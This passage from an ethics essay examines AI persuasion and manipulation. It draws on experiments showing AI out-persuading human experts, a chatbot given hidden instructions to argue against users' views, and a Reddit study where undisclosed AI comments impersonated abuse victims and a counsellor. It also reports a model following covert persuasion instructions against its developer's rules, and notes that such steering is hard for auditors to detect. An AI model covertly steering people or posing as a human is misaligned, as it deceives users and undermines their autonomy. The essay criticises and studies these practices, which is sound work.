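Formosa would let the agent override the patient's refusal of treatment if nothing else could preserve her rational capacities, but not merely to make her happier. The shared-ends reading could permit or forbid steering her, depending on whether we count her end of getting well or her end of avoiding pain. On Fahmy's account, steering her wrongs her if she has a right to decide about her own treatment, and hardly anyone doubts that competent patients have that right.

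The agent can still tell her that it thinks she is making a mistake, explain why, and ask whether it may raise the subject again next week.

### How well AI persuades people

Open argument respects the patient only if she can judge what she hears, and recent experiments give some reason to doubt that people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI systems moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had picked the topics, been paid to prepare for about eight hours,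 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

In the last experiment, the persuaders asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

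An AI agent can therefore be open about its aim and still depend on people's ignorance. If it chooses claims for their effect, whether or not they are true, the listener knows that it is trying to persuade her but not that it is misleading her, so it fails Korsgaard's test. If its claims are true but come too fast to check, she can still walk away but can't weigh them properly, so an agent meant to let her judge for herself would present them more slowly.

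Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and by then the human persuaders had no detectable effect.

Covert persuasion was much less effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to a chatbot they had built. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

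The researchers measured support for paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from no effect, while a single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, covert argument had a detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

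One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, and 40% of that group never came across the subject. After five weeks it had reached only a third of them, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The share it had reached then almost doubled. Participants could still talk about whatever they liked, but the researchers chose these topics to give the chatbot openings, so shaping people's options was here part of persuading them.

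These results create a puzzle for Korsgaard's test, because if AI can persuade people who see what it is doing, a covert persuader may not need their ignorance to change their minds. It may still need their ignorance to get them to listen, though. The open conversation was part of a paid survey, but in ordinary life, someone who notices that her assistant is pushing a policy can change the subject or switch to a different assistant. Even the restrained covert version made people slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to go on using it.

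### Why a small effect doesn't settle the matter

On the agent-focused tests, a company that had tried this on its customers could have wronged them even if it hardly changed their opinions. Mythos 5 tried to use the software maintainer even though he turned its code down, and the salesperson who threatened his office manager did her no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the salesperson's case to suggest that we can wrong people by using them merely as means without harming them.

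The size of the effect is also a poor guide to who has a complaint. The open conversation changed far more minds, but the people in it could see what the chatbot was doing and argue back, while the covert group couldn't object because they hadn't noticed the influence.

It is harder to say what the company would owe the 40% who never came across an argument. The chatbot had a plan for them but never got to carry it out, so it may not have used them. They could still reasonably resent an assistant that was waiting for a chance to work against their opinions.

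The size of an effect matters on the rational consent reading, because people have less reason to refuse something that barely affects them. But Velez and colleagues note that effects this small could matter in a close election, so a company with a hundred million users might swing one while hardly changing anyone's mind. We should therefore ask, as with agents that phone strangers, what people could accept as a general practice.

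### The Reddit experiment

The participants in that study had at least agreed to take part in research. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without disclosing that an AI had written them. The forum's moderators made this public that April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had also used a second AI model to guess posters' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the comments could appeal to each of them.

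Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to Ho (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study. They said they had checked every comment for harm, that the subject was too important to leave unstudied, and that people there ask for arguments against their views.

The last point is partly right, since nobody who posts there can complain just because a stranger tried to change her mind. But she has invited arguments from people. When a man describes being abused, she gives his account weight because she takes it for testimony, and in this case the man didn't exist.

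The researchers also said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. This comes close to admitting that they failed Korsgaard's test, since their plan depended on the posters not knowing about the AI. The moderators say they would have refused if asked.

Much respectable psychology would fail the same test, so the dispute is really about when research may go ahead without consent. In an interview with the Swiss research magazine Horizons, Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out what she would have looked for on an ethics committee:

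- The study exposes people only to the sort of risk they face in daily life.
- No other scientific method could answer the question.
- The knowledge is worth the loss of consent.
- The researchers tell people as soon as possible, explain why they didn't ask, and let them withdraw their data.

She would also have required permission from the moderators, just as someone who studies pupils asks the school first.

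The first three conditions resemble the rational consent reading, since they concern whether people would have good reason to agree. The university reasoned similarly when it said the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. But Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category. It is also doubtful that the study met the second condition. The moderators point out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. Velez and colleagues later studied covert persuasion with people who had agreed to take part. They list this as a limitation, because people who expect persuasion may resist it. So the Zurich researchers could probably have learned much, but not all, of what they wanted with consent, and medical researchers routinely accept that kind of loss.

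The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study was "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to inform participants as much as possible, according to Swissinfo. The moderators say that the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the lead researcher received a formal warning and that the team decided not to publish.

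*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that the researchers also falsely told the AI models that the users had consented. If a model can rely on such a statement at all, these models were like Kleingeld's Immanuela, who was misled when her subject's twin faked consent, and the fault lay with the people who misled them.

A statement collected by the AI Incident Database says that the experiment also failed the groups whom the AI impersonated, the forum itself, and other researchers, who depend on public trust. The experiment misrepresented black men and abuse survivors, which can be wrong in itself, but it didn't use those groups in general, so the mere-means prohibition doesn't obviously cover these complaints. The damage to the forum may last longest. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for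 ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum will now trust that they aren't talking to bots.

### Agreeing in general and approving afterwards

A reader's comment under that article suggests a way to get consent without spoiling an experiment, and credits the idea to the ethicist Sissela Bok. Researchers who can't ask people about a particular secret can ask whether they accept secrets of that type. Here, the researchers could have asked the forum's members whether they would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research. The commenter suspects that most would have said no.

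Velez and colleagues obtained roughly this kind of consent. Their participants knew that they were in a study with an end date and that they might see persuasive information, but they didn't know its subject or which side it would support. That seems good enough for an experiment about basic income.

The same sentence in an assistant's terms of use would be worth much less. Few people would read it, it would have no end date, and a user can't withdraw from influence that she can't detect. The rule suggested earlier for couriers seems right here too. They agree to any purpose within limits that both sides understand. Someone who gets an assistant to help with her email expects it to suggest wording, and perhaps to remind her to reply, but not to try to change her political views.

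General consent covers more when the person has chosen the purpose herself. A man who tells his assistant to get him exercising by whatever tricks work can hardly object when it books him a tennis court for Saturday. Wright's patient could give a similar instruction about her treatment, and the agent would then have her actual consent to the steering. If she later told it to stop, it should normally stop. Parfit thinks people can rationally bind themselves in advance, but his examples are surgery and rescues that would be dangerous to interrupt, whereas an appointment is easy to cancel.

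Suppose instead that she never gave that instruction, but the agent steers her into the treatment and she is grateful afterwards. Parfit gives approval afterwards less weight than consent beforehand. Another reason to be careful with later approval is that an agent that changes people's minds can create the approval it relies on. Anyone the covert chatbot had won over to basic income would probably be glad of the change, because she would now think her new view was right.

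Her approval means more if she knows how the agent did it. She could then consistently be glad to be well and angry that the agent hid the page about pain. Hurst's debrief gives people this knowledge. It comes too late for them to consent to the deception, but it gives them a real choice about what the researchers do with their data from then on.

### What the rules forbid

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty.

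The harm condition makes the Act much more permissive than the possible consent reading. The travel program probably escapes the ban, since overpaying for a hotel is seldom a significant harm. An agent that steers a frightened patient towards a treatment she needs probably does too. A law with heavy fines can't practically apply to every slanted list, but the condition leaves most of the wrongs discussed here to other laws and to the companies themselves.

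Developers' own rules are stricter on paper. Anthropic's constitution for Claude requires it to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. Claude may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution makes no exception for harmless manipulation. It also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, which is very close to Korsgaard's test. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec told its models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or omission. They allowed general political persuasion but not political messages designed to exploit a particular person's characteristics, which roughly describes the Zurich researchers' personalised comments.

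A model won't necessarily follow rules like these. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two models behind Velez and colleagues' chatbot, argued the side its hidden instructions gave it in 53 of 60 simulated openings, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's rule.

Outsiders may have to check whether chatbots are steering people's opinions. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes, so auditors could send it the same questions over time and see whether its answers begin to favor one side. Their own chatbot's persuasion would have been harder to detect, because it argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so an auditor would have had to pose as both.
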